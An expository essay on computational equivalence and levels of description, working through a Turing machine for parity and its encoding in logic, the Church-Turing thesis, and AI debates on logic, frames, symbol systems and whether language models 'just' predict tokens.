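# Computational equivalence and the choice of a level of description for intelligent systems

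## Writing any computation as a Turing machine or in logic

Two systems for describing calculation are computationally equivalent when each can compute everything the other can. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several exact definitions of "computable" that looked very different. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus repeatedly substitutes one expression into another, while Alan Turing's definition uses an imaginary machine with a paper tape. All of these definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Computability and Complexity* (2004). Nearly every modern programming language also covers them, if one ignores the limits of real memory.

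The result seems to bear on how to describe an intelligent system. One can describe a chess program as electrical charges moving through a chip, as a list of instructions, as a search through possible moves, or as an attempt to win. Each of these is a level of description, a choice of which features to mention and which to leave out. Some people infer that the choice hardly matters, since one standard notation can express any computation. Others answer that which description is useful depends on the effort of using it, on the system's internal organisation, or on the purpose of the person describing it. Judging between these views requires knowing what the equivalence theorems establish, and a very small example shows most of it.

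### A machine for parity

A mathematical function pairs each input with one output, but it does not specify how to compute the output from the input. For example, the parity function takes a string of bits (0s and 1s) and outputs 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The string 1011 has three 1s, so its parity is 1.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for finding a function's output, and one function can have many algorithms. For parity, one algorithm counts the ones and then checks whether the total is odd. Another reads from left to right and keeps track only of whether the count so far is even or odd.

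In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wanted an exact account of what step-by-step procedures can achieve. He started with a person calculating with pencil and paper and simplified the process to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the square's contents determine what it writes there, whether it then moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. It can keep track of what it scanned earlier only through its state or marks on the tape.

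Here is a Turing machine for parity, in the five-part format from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, with "stay" added as an option for the last step.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | right | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | right | Odd |
| Even | blank | 0 | stay | Halt |
| Odd | 0 | 0 | right | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | right | Even |
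| Odd | blank | 1 | stay | Halt |

The machine starts in state Even on the leftmost bit. On 1011, with the squares numbered from 0, it runs as follows.

| Time | State | Square scanned | Symbol there | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 0 | 1 | 1011 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | 0 | 1011 |
| 2 | Odd | 2 | 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | Even | 3 | 1 | 1011 |
| 4 | Odd | 4 | blank | 1011 |
| 5 | Halt | 4 | 1 | 10111 |

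The 1 in square 4 is the answer. Six rules are enough for strings of any length because the machine only has to store one bit of information about the symbols it has read. The names "Even" and "Odd" are there for the reader, and the machine would run the same way if the states were renamed q₁ and q₂.

A rule table is a finite string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the rule table of any other machine as part of its input and does what that machine would do. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can compute everything a Turing machine can.

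### The same machine as logical formulas

Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, is the formal language of objects, properties, relations, "all" and "some", with fixed rules of proof. To write the parity machine in it, let the objects be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They do double duty, as moments of time and as labels for squares, which is also how Turing did it. The vocabulary is short:

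- Even(t), Odd(t), Halt(t): the machine is in that state at time t.
- Head(t, x): the machine scans square x at time t.
- Zero(t, x), One(t, x), Blank(t, x): the content of square x at time t.
- Next(x, y): y comes directly after x. Before(x, y): y comes somewhere after x.

The sign ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". The starting position for the input 1011 is one long conjunction:

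Even(0) ∧ Head(0, 0) ∧ One(0, 0) ∧ Zero(0, 1) ∧ One(0, 2) ∧ One(0, 3) ∧ Blank(0, 4)

A few formulas put the numbers in order: Next(0, 1), Next(1, 2) and so on up to Next(4, 5), together with

∀x∀y [Next(x, y) → Before(x, y)]

∀x∀y∀z [Before(x, y) ∧ Before(y, z) → Before(x, z)]

Each line of the rule table becomes one formula. The line for state Even and symbol 1 is

∀t∀t′∀x∀x′ [Even(t) ∧ Head(t, x) ∧ One(t, x) ∧ Next(t, t′) ∧ Next(x, x′) → Odd(t′) ∧ Head(t′, x′) ∧ One(t′, x)]

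In words, if the machine is in state Even and scans a 1, then at the next moment it is in state Odd and scans the next square, and the square it just left holds a 1. The other five lines follow the same pattern, except that the head stays on x in the two halting rules.

One more formula is necessary, and it is easy to forget. It covers the squares that the machine is not scanning:

∀t∀t′∀x∀z [Head(t, x) ∧ Next(t, t′) ∧ (Before(x, z) ∨ Before(z, x)) → (Zero(t, z) → Zero(t′, z)) ∧ (One(t, z) → One(t′, z)) ∧ (Blank(t, z) → Blank(t′, z))]

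Under the formula for unread squares, square z keeps its symbol at the next moment if the machine is scanning some other square. A physical tape keeps its symbols without such a rule, but in logic nothing carries over from one moment to the next unless the premises imply it. At time 0, the rule for Even and 1 yields Odd(1) and Head(1, 1). Without the formula, the proof could not continue from there, because the starting position fixes the content of square 1 only at time 0. The formula supplies the missing fact, Zero(1, 1).

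Five applications of the rules and ten of the formula for unread squares (one for each square and step that matters) lead to Halt(5), Head(5, 4) and One(5, 4). Hence this sentence is provable:

∃t∃x [Halt(t) ∧ Head(t, x) ∧ One(t, x)]

The machine halts on a 1. The proof follows the machine's run step by step. For an input of n bits, it uses the rules n + 1 times and the formula for unread squares n(n + 1)/2 times.

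The philosopher Saul Kripke thought this correspondence held for calculation in general. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded a computation as a deduction whose premises are the instructions. The entry adds that the successful execution of any string of instructions has a deductive form, even if no computer could carry them out.

Translation also works in the other direction. Turing described a machine that generates every provable formula of predicate logic, one after another. To compute parity with it, one waits until it produces either "if these premises hold, the machine halts on a 1" or the matching formula for 0. One of the two must eventually appear because the parity machine always halts. The incorrect one cannot appear because the rules of proof never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This theorem generator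 and the six-rule machine are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Their internal workings have almost nothing in common, so they are far from strongly equivalent, which would require the same algorithm with the same basic operations.

### Why no machine can decide provability

Turing himself encoded machines in logic to settle the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, which the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a mechanical method that determines, for any formula of predicate logic, whether it is provable. *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Hilbert's colleague Heinrich Behmann, who in 1921 compared such a method to the philosophers' stone because it would let mathematicians hand over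 the proving of theorems to labourers.

The theorem generator eventually produces every provable formula. If a formula is not provable, however, we wait forever without learning that the generator will never produce it.

Turing first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. The machines in his paper are meant to print the digits of an infinite sequence, rather than halt with an answer as the parity machine does. He called a machine "circle-free" if it never stops printing digits. Suppose a tester could tell from any rule table whether the machine it describes is circle-free. One could then build a machine H that uses the tester on all rule tables in numerical order. Whenever a table passes, H computes and prints one digit of that machine's output: the first digit for the first machine to pass, the second digit for the second,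 and so on. Every test and every such calculation ends, so H is itself circle-free.

But H has a rule table too, so at some point H reaches its own, and the tester has to pass it as circle-free. If it is the fiftieth table to pass, H must now find the fiftieth digit of its own output, and its only instruction for doing so leads back to the same task. H never prints another digit, so it is not circle-free after all, and the tester cannot exist.

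Turing then considered a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints a 0. A method for answering it would also reveal whether a machine prints infinitely many 0s. One could make copies of the machine in which another mark replaces the first 0, the first two 0s, and so on, then build a helper machine that prints a 0 if it finds a copy that never prints one. If the helper never prints a 0, the original prints infinitely many. The same procedure works for 1s, and the two answers together would recreate the tester. So no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0.

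The logical encoding carries this result over to proofs. For each machine M, Turing constructed a formula Un(M). Its "if" part holds the starting position, the ordering of the numbers and the rules of M, and its "then" part is the claim that at some time some square holds a 0. He proved two lemmas:

- If M ever prints a 0, then Un(M) is provable. The proof follows the run of M step by step, as in the parity example.
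- If Un(M) is provable, then M does print a 0. A provable formula is true however one interprets its predicates, and on the intended interpretation Un(M) means that a 0 appears.

A mechanical test for provability, applied to Un(M), would therefore decide whether M ever prints a 0, which no machine can do. Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier, with a proof that did not mention machines.

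Turing's version contained a slip, partly in the clause about unread squares. In a 1937 correction, Turing explained that one could not prove from his axioms that two squares further along is a different place from one square further along, so a proof could never use the clause. He fixed this by adding a relation for "precedes", which is the source of Before in the parity encoding.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all formulas, but individual formulas can still be easy. The parity sentence, for example, has a short proof. Changing the description also does not remove a general limit. If no method can settle some question for every machine, rewriting the machines as formulas will not produce one.

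### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The Church-Turing thesis goes beyond the equivalence results between formal systems by connecting these systems with the informal idea of an effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps. A person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method.

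Turing supported this with an analysis of human calculators. A person can tell apart only finitely many symbols and can take in only so much at a glance. For example, nobody sees immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter as well, since otherwise some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He also gave a version that avoids states of mind, in which the person stops after every step and leaves a written note on how to continue. The agreement among the different formal definitions is further evidence, although critics have pointed out that they could all share the same mistake. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved, and he later placed a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". Kripke and others have since argued that the thesis can be proved. Their proofs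 rest on assumptions that can be doubted, though few people seriously question the thesis itself.

The Church–Turing thesis is about which functions are computable, and it leaves out much that a builder or a scientist would want to know.

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't limit the time or memory a computation may use. The extended Church-Turing thesis, a different and much later claim, is about speed. It is the claim that if any device computes a function in T(n) steps on inputs of size n, a Turing machine can do it in at most T(n) raised to some fixed power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Church-Turing thesis treats this as an empirical hypothesis, which quantum computers may turn out to refute. As for memory, a Turing machine's tape has no end, and according to the same encyclopedia's entry on Turing machines, some computable functions may need more memory than one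 could build from all the atoms in the universe.

The thesis does not cover internal organisation either. In some parallel systems, every cell updates at the same moment. A Turing machine changes one square at a time, so it can calculate what such a system will do but cannot perform even one of the system's steps as a single step. Turing set aside interaction on the second page of his argument. He distinguished automatic machines, whose every move follows from their state and the scanned symbol, from "choice machines", which stop and wait for an outside operator, and he confined the paper to the automatic kind. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich points out that Turing machines can simulate interactive algorithms too, but he limits this claim to the relation between input and output.

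The thesis does not cover brains either, or physical systems in general. The philosopher John Searle wrote that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The encyclopedia objects that Church and Turing were concerned with what a person can calculate by rote, and that their arguments do not support a claim about simulating physical systems. That claim may well be true, but it depends on the laws of physics and needs its own evidence.

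### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr gave a well-known account of three levels that a fuller description of any information-processing system contains: what the system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

For the parity machine, the "what" is the parity function. The "why" depends on where someone uses the machine. One common use is to detect errors. The run above ended with 10111 on the tape, which is the original message followed by its parity bit. Adding the parity bit always makes the number of ones even, so a receiver who runs the same machine on 10111 gets 0. If one bit flips on the way, the receiver gets 1 and knows that something went wrong. The rule table doesn't show this purpose, and someone could use the same table to work out whether a lamp is on after a series of switch presses.

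At the level of the algorithm, the machine reads from left to right and changes state at every 1, so its state represents the parity of the 1s read so far. A machine that counts all the 1s and then checks whether the total is odd or even computes the same function by a different algorithm. The hardware could be cogwheels, transistors or a clerk with a pencil.

Weak equivalence concerns only the "what" part of Marr's first level. Two weakly equivalent systems may differ in purpose, algorithm and material.

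### The equivalence argument

The inference from these theorems to a view about intelligent systems is the equivalence argument. It has four steps, and the first two are always the same:

1. Everything that matters in the behaviour of an intelligent system S is computation.
2. For any computation, one can write a version in a formalism F (say, Turing machine rules or predicate logic) that gives the same output for every input.

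The third and fourth steps depend on what the argument is for.

| Version | Step 3 (the step in dispute) | Step 4 (conclusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Building | To build S, one needs only something that gives the outputs of S. | The choice of formalism makes no difference to the builder. |
| Understanding | To understand S, one needs only a description that yields its outputs. | The version in F explains S as well as any other description. |
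| "Just" | If a description in F yields all the outputs of S, then S does nothing beyond what F can express. | S is just moving symbols on a tape, or just applying rules of proof. |

Step 2 holds for anything a person or a digital computer can work out by following rules. Step 1 raises no problem when S is a computer program, but when S is a brain it assumes the empirical claim about simulation. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, the inference from having the same output to being adequate for some further purpose.

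The parity example counts somewhat against all three versions. The theorem generator has the right outputs, but an engineer who wanted a parity checker would not build one that searches through the theorems of logic. Someone with the rule table, its states renamed q₁ and q₂, could predict every output without noticing that the machine has anything to do with odd and even. Because the translation works in both directions, it is hard to see how it could show that a system is "just" one of the two things. By the same reasoning, the tape machine is just proving theorems and the theorem generator is just moving symbols on a tape. A defender of the "just" claim would need a further reason to treat one description as basic.

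Programmers have long been wary of the building version. In *Epigrams on Programming*, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis (1982) warned of the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". He compared the difference between a Turing machine and a modern computer to the difference between Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest and a Hilton hotel on the summit. He also defined a low-level language as one whose programs require "attention to the irrelevant". The logical version of the parity machine fits this definition, since processing four bits takes ten applications of a formula about squares that haven't changed. How serious the problem is depends on the overhead, the extra time, memory or length that a translation adds, which one can calculate for many pairs of formalisms.

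## The view that equivalence makes the choice of description secondary

Supporters of this view accept that some notations are easier to work with than others, and none of them recommends programming in Turing machine rules. But they regard ease of use as a practical matter that has no bearing on what a system knows or does. In artificial intelligence (AI), the view developed in the 1970s during a dispute over predicate logic.

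### Frames as logic in another notation

In 1965, Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of proof designed for computers. Researchers hoped it would be a general engine for reasoning. A user would describe a problem in logical formulas, state the solution as a theorem and leave the rest to the prover. Moore (1982) explains in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* that the results were disappointing because the number of possible steps could grow exponentially with the number of formulas, so even moderately complex problems took too long. Many people concluded that logic itself was bad for AI.

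Several rival notations were available. Marvin Minsky of MIT had proposed frames, which describe a typical object or situation with a list of slots to fill in. A frame for a house might have slots for its kitchen, its owner and its address. Others used semantic networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for things and labelled links for relations between them.

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes replied in "In Defence of Logic" (1977) that the critics had confused logic with one way of using it. Logic explains what formulas mean by describing how the world would have to be for them to be true, and it does not prescribe any search procedure. Hayes thought that anyone who proposes another notation should give the same kind of explanation, since otherwise there is no way to tell whether two notations express the same thing.

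In "The Logic of Frames" (1979), he worked out such an account for frames, and most of it turned out to be predicate logic. The house frame, for example, amounts to something like this:

∀x [House(x) → ∃y Kitchen(x, y) ∧ ∃z Owner(x, z) ∧ ∃w Address(x, w)]

In words, every house has a kitchen, an owner and an address. Filling in a slot for a particular house adds a simple fact, such as Owner(house7, Ann). Bernhard Nebel's encyclopedia article *Frame-Based Systems* quotes Hayes's claim that frames are mostly "just a new syntax for parts of first order logic". Nebel agrees that frames can't express anything new, though he thinks they may have other advantages. People made the same claim about semantic networks so often that Brachman and Israel (1984), in *Some Remarks on the Semantics of Representation Languages*, asked them to be clear first about what predicate logic is.

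Hayes's argument is better than an appeal to Turing-completeness alone. A Turing machine can imitate a frame system, but its rules would look nothing like the frames. Hayes translates a frame slot by slot into a formula of about the same length. The translation preserves meaning because the frame and the formula rule out exactly the same situations.

Robert Moore of SRI International took the argument further with a puzzle. Three blocks, A, B and C, stand in a row in that order. A is green, C is blue, and the colour of B is unknown. The problem is to determine whether a green block is next to one that isn't green. The answer is yes, because if B is green, it is next to C, and if B isn't green, it is next to A. To solve the puzzle, one has to see that something has a property without knowing which thing has it, that B is either green or not green, and that the same conclusion follows in both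 cases.

Moore claimed that any formalism that can do this is to that extent a logic, however it looks. He described a theorem prover in which a graph of links between formulas held all the necessary information, so the program never explicitly stored the formulas' structure. If that still counts as a logical representation, he saw no clear test for what doesn't. He therefore gave up on dividing formalisms into logical and non-logical ones and asked which logical features each one has.

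Even this broad definition of logic excluded some systems, so the claim was not true of everything. As far as Moore knew, none of the inference methods used in medical expert systems at the time could reason by cases in general. The systems' designers had worked through particular cases in advance, and a system would fail on any they had not foreseen.

Moore also showed that logically equivalent descriptions can behave very differently in a computer. One example uses the rule that a number is less than y if the next number up is less than y. A prover that works backwards from its goal will attempt to prove that 3 is less than y by proving that 4 is, then 5, and so on forever. If it works forwards from the fact that 5 is less than 9, it derives that 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 are also less than 9 and stops. Moore also gave three definitions of "above" in terms of "on" that are equivalent for any finite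 pile of objects. One is useful for listing everything above a given object, another is useful for listing everything below it, and the third is hard to control for any purpose. He concluded that the provers of the 1960s needed better control over their deductions and more carefully chosen axioms, but that this was no reason to abandon logic.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, gave a different reason for treating notation as secondary. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, starts from the levels at which engineers already describe computers: electrical circuits, logic circuits that process bits, and programs that process symbols. Each level has its own components and laws. One can define a level on its own terms or in terms of the level below, and Newell regarded neither definition as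 more fundamental.

Newell proposed another level above the program level, the knowledge level. A system at this level is an agent with goals, knowledge and a set of actions it can take. Its behavior follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. We use this law when we expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and wants to come.

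A description at this level leaves out how an agent stores its knowledge. If one agent uses frames and another uses logical formulas, but they have the same knowledge, goals and abilities, the principle of rationality gives the same prediction for both. Newell described logics as "simply one class of representations among many", though uniquely suited to analysing what a system knows. He did not think that agents should generally reason by manipulating logical formulas. Moore agreed with him about analysis but objected that Newell had no real argument against logical reasoning beyond the failures of the 1960s.

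Newell, however, believed that levels depend on the system itself as well as on how we choose to look at it. One can describe any object by its mass and ignore its appearance, but one can describe an electronic circuit as a system of logic gates only if its voltages reliably behave like 0s and 1s. Newell treated the existence of a knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

Newell also admitted that the knowledge level is only an approximation. If two goals require incompatible actions, the principle of rationality doesn't determine which action the agent will take. He considered extensions, such as preferences between goals and calculations of expected value, and concluded that no such principle could determine the action in every situation. A full description of an intelligent system also needs the symbol level.

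One of his examples, a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, shows why. The problem is to determine whether dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can cover the remaining 62. A program that tries every arrangement has to search through an enormous number of them. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell said that examples like this led researchers to treat representation as where the real intelligence lies.

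The equivalence theorems don't apply to this improvement, because counting colours is not a translation of the original problem. It is quick because it leaves out where the squares are. Similarly, the parity machine records only whether the count is odd or even, not the count itself. Translating a description into another language that preserves everything does not show which parts could have been left out.

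### McDermott's loss of faith

Default values were the one gap in Hayes's translation of frames. A frame for birds might record that a bird flies unless there is contrary information. In ordinary predicate logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so if "Tweety flies" follows from what we know, it still follows after we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle were among those who developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion.

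One hope was that these logics could replace statements like the parity machine's formula about unread squares with a single default that everything stays as it is unless something changes it. Steve Hanks and McDermott tested this idea in 1986 on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at another person. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies. But the logics they examined also allowed a version in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, for no stated reason, and the victim survives. In the first version the victim stops being alive, and in the second the gun stops being loaded. Each version therefore has one exception to the default, and nothing in the logics favoured the intended one.

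McDermott then turned against the programme he had worked in. His "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) criticized the plan of writing down in logic what a system should know before deciding how a program will use it. The plan makes sense if most reasoning is deduction, because the formulas then determine which conclusions are correct, regardless of the program. McDermott came to think few interesting inferences are deductions. For example, a mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust has not deduced anything. If the conclusions depend on how the program guesses and weighs evidence, the formulas alone do not determine what the system will conclude.

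Supporters of logic can reply that the issue is whether deduction could usefully produce the same conclusions people reach, not whether people reach them by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry may see that a triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and a program can deduce the same fact from axioms. That may be enough for someone building a program, but not for someone who wants to understand how people think, because the program matches the person only in its answer.

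Several researchers wrote commentaries on McDermott's paper. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has reasons to believe there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it, and thought he had not gone far enough in criticising logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's criticism of logic but not with his gloomy conclusion. He argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on motives as well as beliefs. An agent could make endless correct deductions from any set of beliefs, nearly all of them useless, and the beliefs do not determine which are worth making. Doyle still wanted designers to specify a system before programming it. The specification would have to include the system's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs, but the finished program would not need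 to contain any of it in that form.

Hayes and John McCarthy both chose predicate logic, but they still had most of the work of choosing a description left to do, and they disagreed about how to do it. Hayes had proposed a formal theory of everyday physics based on the regions of space and time that things occupy. McCarthy, who had started the logical approach to AI in the 1950s, wrote in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that this was the wrong track, because it made most common-sense reasoning about physical things needlessly cumbersome.

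### Robots and networks as symbol systems

There was a similar argument about symbols. In 1976, Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that builds and changes structures made of symbols, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Newell noted in his address that such systems are universal computers described in a different way.

By the early 1990s, some researchers thought they had counterexamples. Rodney Brooks of MIT was building insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors, with no central plan or map of the world. Supporters of this approach, often called situated action, argued that one could not understand such rapid interaction with the world in terms of symbols. Alonso Vera and Simon disagreed in "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation" (1993). They pointed out that such a robot turns sensor readings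 into internal patterns, which other processes use to control the motors. They counted a pattern as a symbol if it denotes something, such as an obstacle ahead. By this definition, the reactive robots were symbol systems, and so was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van using camera images.

David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who had built ALVINN, objected in 1994. They argued that if a network that maps a camera image to a steering direction counts as a symbol system, then almost any working controller does, and the hypothesis that intelligence requires symbols no longer explains anything. They wanted to reserve the word "symbol" for elements that a system can combine into new structures, which it can then operate on.

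In their reply, Vera and Simon kept the broad definition. In their view, a pattern is a symbol if it denotes something, and ALVINN's patterns denote features of the road and directions of the wheel. ALVINN and a program that manipulates sentences would then be different kinds of symbol system.

The broad definition excludes some things, since nothing inside a falling stone denotes the ground, but it makes the original hypothesis much less interesting. Brooks and his critics disagreed about whether robots should have explicit plans and models of the world. Calling both kinds of robot symbolic does not settle which kind to build. Moore's broad definition of logic was more useful because he went on to name particular abilities that some systems lacked.

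Pineda (2019) defends an extreme form of this view in *The Mode of Computing*. Since engineers specify neural networks as computable functions and run them on ordinary computers, he concludes that these networks are Turing machines. In his view, the division between symbolic and "sub-symbolic" systems comes from human interpretation and does not exist in the machine. Yet he also cites proofs that a suitable kind of neural network can express every Turing machine, and these would equally support the conclusion that all symbolic programs are neural networks.

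Pineda's argument is convincing about the computer, which does the same kind of thing whichever program it runs, but less convincing about the program. A network that recognises faces and a list of tax rules may run on the same laptop, but a programmer would usually correct the network's mistakes by collecting more examples and training it again, and would correct the tax program's mistakes by looking for the faulty rule.

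### Nardo's criterion for "just"

People have revived the "just" version of the equivalence argument to describe language models. They often say that a language model isn't really writing poetry or reasoning about causes because it is just predicting tokens, which are words and pieces of words. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, Cleo Nardo argues that most sentences of this form make no sense.

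Nardo borrows the idea of reduction from computer science. Task X reduces to task Y if, for every algorithm A that performs Y, there is an algorithm B that performs X with the help of A. Together, A and B must not use much more time, memory or other resources on X than A uses on Y. By Nardo's criterion, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing".

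For example, suppose that one device computes the parity of any string, and another checks messages that end in a parity bit for errors. The first can also check for errors, because a message with its parity bit contains an error if its parity is 1. The second can compute the parity of any string if we add a 0 to the end, because it then reports an error exactly when the string has an odd number of ones. It would be odd to insist that the first device isn't really checking for errors when it is used this way.

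The argument behind the criterion goes roughly like this:

1. To say that a machine does X is to say that someone could use it to get X done at little extra cost.
2. If X and Y reduce to each other, anyone who can use a machine for one of them can use it for the other at little extra cost.
3. So whenever it is true that the machine does Y, it is also true that it does X.
4. So the question of which one it is really doing has no answer.

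Nardo supports the first step with everyday examples. A phone only lights up pixels, but we say that Google Maps finds the shortest route to the pub because we can easily use it to find the route. The physical state of a phone does not determine what its strings of bits stand for, since the same string could be a number, a word or a date. Nardo therefore accepts only one use of "just" as sensible, the claim that a machine is just changing voltages. Someone who says that it multiplies matrices is already using a higher-level description, and Nardo sees no principled place to stop between multiplying matrices and recognising dogs. Nardo prefers to state the criterion in terms of physical tasks and physical resources such as energy and money, partly because those are the resources people care about.

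The equivalence criterion doesn't apply to the claim that a language model "only predicts tokens", because predicting tokens and writing poems are not equivalent tasks. A program can turn a token predictor into a writer of poems by repeatedly choosing a likely token and adding it to the text, but a machine that only writes poems is no help in predicting the next word of a tenancy agreement. The first reduction is still enough to answer the claim. One can easily get a poem out of the model, so in Nardo's sense it writes poems as well as predicting tokens. Anyone who disagrees would have to say that writing a poem involves more than producing one.

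Nardo also points out that a warning about AI does not depend on the choice of words. Someone may worry that the 2023 model GPT-4 simulates deceptive characters. If a critic replies that it only predicts tokens, that person can describe the same danger in those terms, though at greater length: the model learned from text in which people deceive each other, so it may continue a conversation as a deceptive person would.

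One commenter tested the definition on the poet Rilke. If Rilke writes a poem and I copy it, putting the poem on my page takes little more work than Rilke's writing did, so copying seems to reduce to writing. Yet teachers care a lot about the difference. Nardo replied that these are different tasks. A copier turns one page of any poem into two, while a poet turns a blank page into a poem, which a photocopier cannot do. This is a good answer, but it depends on describing the tasks in a way that shows the difference. If the task were simply to have a Rilke poem on this page by tomorrow, the poet and the photocopier would both succeed. One has to choose a description of the task before applying the criterion.

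Another commenter objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and that a partial match fails in unusual cases, which may be the most important ones. For example, a program might use a stored table to give the correct parity for every string of up to 20 bits, and output 0 for anything longer. In everyday use, "it computes parity" and "it looks up answers in a table" may lead to the same predictions, but at 21 bits only the second leads to the right prediction. The commenter's own example was the game engine Godot, which makes scenes look properly lit without simulating how light moves. Someone who treats it as a simulator of light will be wrong about scenes with strange reflective materials.

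Nardo answered that every description of this kind has limits. A desktop computer can't multiply matrices in the Sun's corona or add numbers with 10²⁰⁰ digits, but we still say that it multiplies and adds, because we mean under normal conditions. In Nardo's view, the statement that a machine does X becomes more true the more reliably the machine does X, the wider the range of conditions, and the harder it is to fool. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, because the question of whether the program computes parity or looks up a table turned out to have a useful answer. For the many pairs of tasks that match only partly, it is useful to ask which description of the machine will still hold when conditions change.

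Nardo's criterion is also much stricter than Turing equivalence. The theorem generator is equivalent to the parity machine however long it takes, but Nardo's limit on extra computation rules it out. The limit is vague because Nardo doesn't specify how much extra computation is too much. Computer scientists often allow the amount to grow as any fixed power of the size of the problem. By that standard, colouring maps and drawing up timetables, in their general forms, reduce to each other, and it would be meaningless to ask which of the two a timetabling program is doing. That conclusion doesn't follow under a stricter limit.

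### What carries over between formalisms

The view is strongest when computing resources don't matter. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it computes parity correctly. As the previous section explained, no machine can decide, for every machine M, whether M ever prints a 0. From any M, we can build a new program that runs M until it prints a 0, then reads its own input and outputs the parity. The new program computes parity if M ever prints a 0, and otherwise it never answers. If a parity checker existed, we could therefore use it to decide whether M ever prints a 0, which is impossible.

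This limit also applies to other formalisms. A program can translate any Turing machine into Python, so a checker for Python programs would also check Turing machines, and therefore cannot exist. The same is true for Turing-complete neural networks, including idealised versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models. The result holds however slow or clumsy the translation is, so one can use whichever formalism makes the proof easiest.

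Turing's universal machine also has a great practical benefit, since engineers don't need to build a new computer for each task. Newell observed that at the level of programs, one can build any programming system inside any other. A programmer can therefore write in a language designed for people and use a compiler to translate the program into instructions for a particular chip. Another compiler can translate the same program for a chip with entirely different instructions, and the programmer doesn't need to know how either chip works.

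Zenil (2014), in *Levels of Abstraction and the Apparent Contradictory Philosophical Legacy of Turing*, concludes that, philosophically, universality collapses the levels of description "in a fundamental way". On his account, a word processor in machine code is the same thing as the word processor on the screen. He still calls levels a practical necessity because people have limited memory and understanding, and nobody could recognize a word processor from its machine code.

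## The view that cost decides between equivalent descriptions

People who hold this view accept the equivalence theorems but deny that differences in time and effort are a minor practical matter. If one description yields an answer in a second and an equivalent one would take centuries, an engineer can use only the fast one. Translating a description can also make it longer, make conclusions harder to find, or force a programmer to rewrite code that seems unrelated to the change.

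### Time on one tape and two

A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as 0110. A Turing machine with one tape can test for palindromes by comparing the two outermost symbols, erasing them, and repeating this on the rest. The head has to move to the far end and back for every pair, so a string of n symbols takes about n²/2 steps. A machine with two tapes, each with its own head, can copy the string onto the second tape, return one head to the start, and then read one copy forwards and the other backwards. This takes three passes, or about 3n steps.

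At a billion steps per second, a string of a million symbols takes the two-tape machine 3 milliseconds and the one-tape machine more than eight minutes. For a billion symbols, the times are 3 seconds and about 16 years.

A cleverer program would not help much, because F. C. Hennie proved in 1965 that every one-tape machine for palindromes needs a number of steps proportional to n² on some inputs. If the middle third of the string is all zeros, the machine has to carry information across it to compare the outer thirds, and only the machine's state travels with the head from one square to the next. A machine with eight states can carry three bits per crossing. The left third holds n/3 bits, so the head has to cross each boundary in the middle about n/9 times. There are about n/3 boundaries, so the machine needs at least roughly n²/27 steps. The parity machine has only one bit to carry, so it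 finishes in a single pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a Turing machine's tape as a limit on its speed but not on its power. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) wanted a Turing-complete basis for an intelligent machine, so that there would be no obvious limit on the patterns it could represent. They did not want to use a Turing machine itself, because some alternatives, such as the random access machine, are much more efficient. A random access machine can go directly to any place in its memory.

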